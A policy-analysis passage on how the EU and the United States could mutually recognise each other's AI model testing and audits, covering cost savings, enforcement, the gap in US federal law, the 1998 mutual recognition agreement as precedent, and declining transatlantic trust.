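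Each side would also have to trust the other's testers. The AI Act already lets testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of European ones if they meet equivalent requirements. The two sides would then need a rule on which updates require a new test, a duty to warn each other of faults, and a way to suspend a careless laboratory.

The savings from recognizing each other's assessments depend on how much the assessments overlap. If each costs €500,000 and 60% of the tests are the same, a company that does both separately pays €1 million. It would pay €700,000 if the governments accepted the shared tests, and €500,000 if they accepted each other's whole assessment. Companies would want to keep these savings, so they would have reason to lobby both governments for the agreement. Either government could respond to a breach by suspending recognition, which would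 penalize the industry concerned rather than unrelated ones such as cheese or steel. But the penalty would be too small to stop a government that badly wanted to cheat.

The biggest gap is on the American side. New York City cannot make a treaty with the EU, and the United States has no federal law requiring such tests, so Brussels has little to recognise. The same problem would arise with advanced general-purpose models, although the White House accord may help to solve it. If the minimum standards due in January 2027 require outside audits that measure the same risks as the EU's code of practice, the AI Office could accept those audits and keep its 36 evaluators for doubtful cases.

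Regulators take time to trust each other's checks, even for well-understood products. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six fields, including telecoms equipment, electrical safety and medicines. The telecoms part worked, but American and European regulators did not rely on each other's inspections of drug factories until after they renegotiated that part in 2017. The American regulator assessed each EU country's inspectors separately and finished in 2019. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charity funded, expect something similar for AI. Their plan for governments leaves integration across borders to the last stage, three to five years in, after the systems for checking claims are working.

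Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, finds that the EU and US are drawing closer on the substance of AI governance while their trust in each other collapses. Scott traces the turning point to a dispute unrelated to technology, the White House's attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. European officials who doubt American intentions on territory will be slower to believe what an American laboratory tells them about a model.
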